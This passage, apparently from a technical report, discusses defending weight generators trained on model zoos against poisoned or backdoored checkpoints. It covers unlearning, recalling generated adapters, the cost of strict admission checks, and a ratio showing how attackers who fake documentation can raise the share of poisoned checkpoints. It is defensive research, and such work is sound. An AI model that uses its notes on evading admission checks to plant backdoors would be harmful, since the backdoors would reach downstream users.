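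Unlearning means adjusting the trained generator so that it behaves as if it had never learned from the checkpoint. This requires a copy of the bad checkpoint and a method that reduces its influence without damaging the rest. The main difficulty is showing that it worked. The most convincing test is a comparison with a generator retrained without the checkpoint, but a builder with enough compute to retrain doesn't need unlearning. A test that needs less compute would generate many networks, measure their distance from the removed checkpoint and try the known trigger on each, but it could miss a rare copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* calls for removal methods that come with verifiable evidence, and TrojAI's results for repaired language models suggest that such evidence will be hard to obtain. The copying experiments of Zeng and colleagues and of Biggs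 and colleagues provide no figures for unlearning in weight generators.

To withdraw the outputs, the operator needs a list of the generated adapters and some way to reach their users. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* warns that withdrawing a model may be difficult once people have stored copies, built it into other systems or fine-tuned it. Within two days, Hugging Face removed one of the malicious models that Ali and Case reported, but people had downloaded it 108 times before it was detected.

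Withdrawing adapters also leaves the generator able to produce more bad ones, so it works best together with retraining. The operator could then rerun the original requests on the retrained generator and offer users replacements. At one minute each, a single machine could generate 10,000 adapters in about a week. The replacements would need their own audit, because retraining changes the whole generator, not just its response to one phrase.

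### What strict admission costs

Every check that rejects checkpoints leaves fewer to train on. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that only 8 per cent of models on Hugging Face include licence details. If the same were true of Falk and colleagues' 22,055 candidates, requiring a licence would leave about 1,760, fewer than the 2,000 they used for training. Another study put the share at 32 per cent, which would leave about 7,000 before any other check.

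A generator trained on a smaller zoo may be more likely to copy its checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues found that a much larger zoo ended detectable copying by G.pt but not by Hyper-Representations, so size is not the only factor. Wang and colleagues warn that without enough variety a generator may learn only a compressed description of its zoo. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) found in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* that including models trained on different image datasets had a large effect on a generator's performance on both familiar and new kinds of data. Quarantining 500 near-duplicates might therefore matter less than quarantining the only 20 checkpoints trained on medical scans.

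Rejecting more checkpoints doesn't always make a zoo safer. Suppose that a check admits a fraction c of clean checkpoints and a fraction b of poisoned ones, and that poisoned ones are rare. Their share of the zoo is then multiplied by about

b/c

A good backdoor detector makes this ratio small, but requiring every checkpoint to have a description of its training data may not reduce it. About half of the models that Falk and colleagues downloaded had no such information, so c would be about 0.5. Attackers can easily invent a description, and if they all did, b would be 1 and the share of poisoned checkpoints would double.

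Documentation is useful for licensing and recalls, but a builder shouldn't count it as protection against attackers unless someone can verify it. Checks on the file itself exclude far fewer useful checkpoints than requiring documentation does. Converting a checkpoint to SafeTensors, for example, removes malicious code while keeping the weights.

How strict the quarantine should be also depends on what the generator is for. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* argues that controls should increase with what a model can do inside an organisation, and accepts weak controls for offline research. That makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but if the researchers later publish the generator, its users inherit any problems the weaker checks missed.

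Quarantined checkpoints can help test whether a generator copies its training data. The test devised by Meehan and colleagues needs real checkpoints that the generator has never seen, and a builder could use converted files that are still awaiting a decision. Nobody would have to run the networks, because the test only measures distances between weights. The files would have to resemble the admitted ones, though, because a group rejected for being unusual would lie farther from the zoo and make ordinary outputs look like copies.
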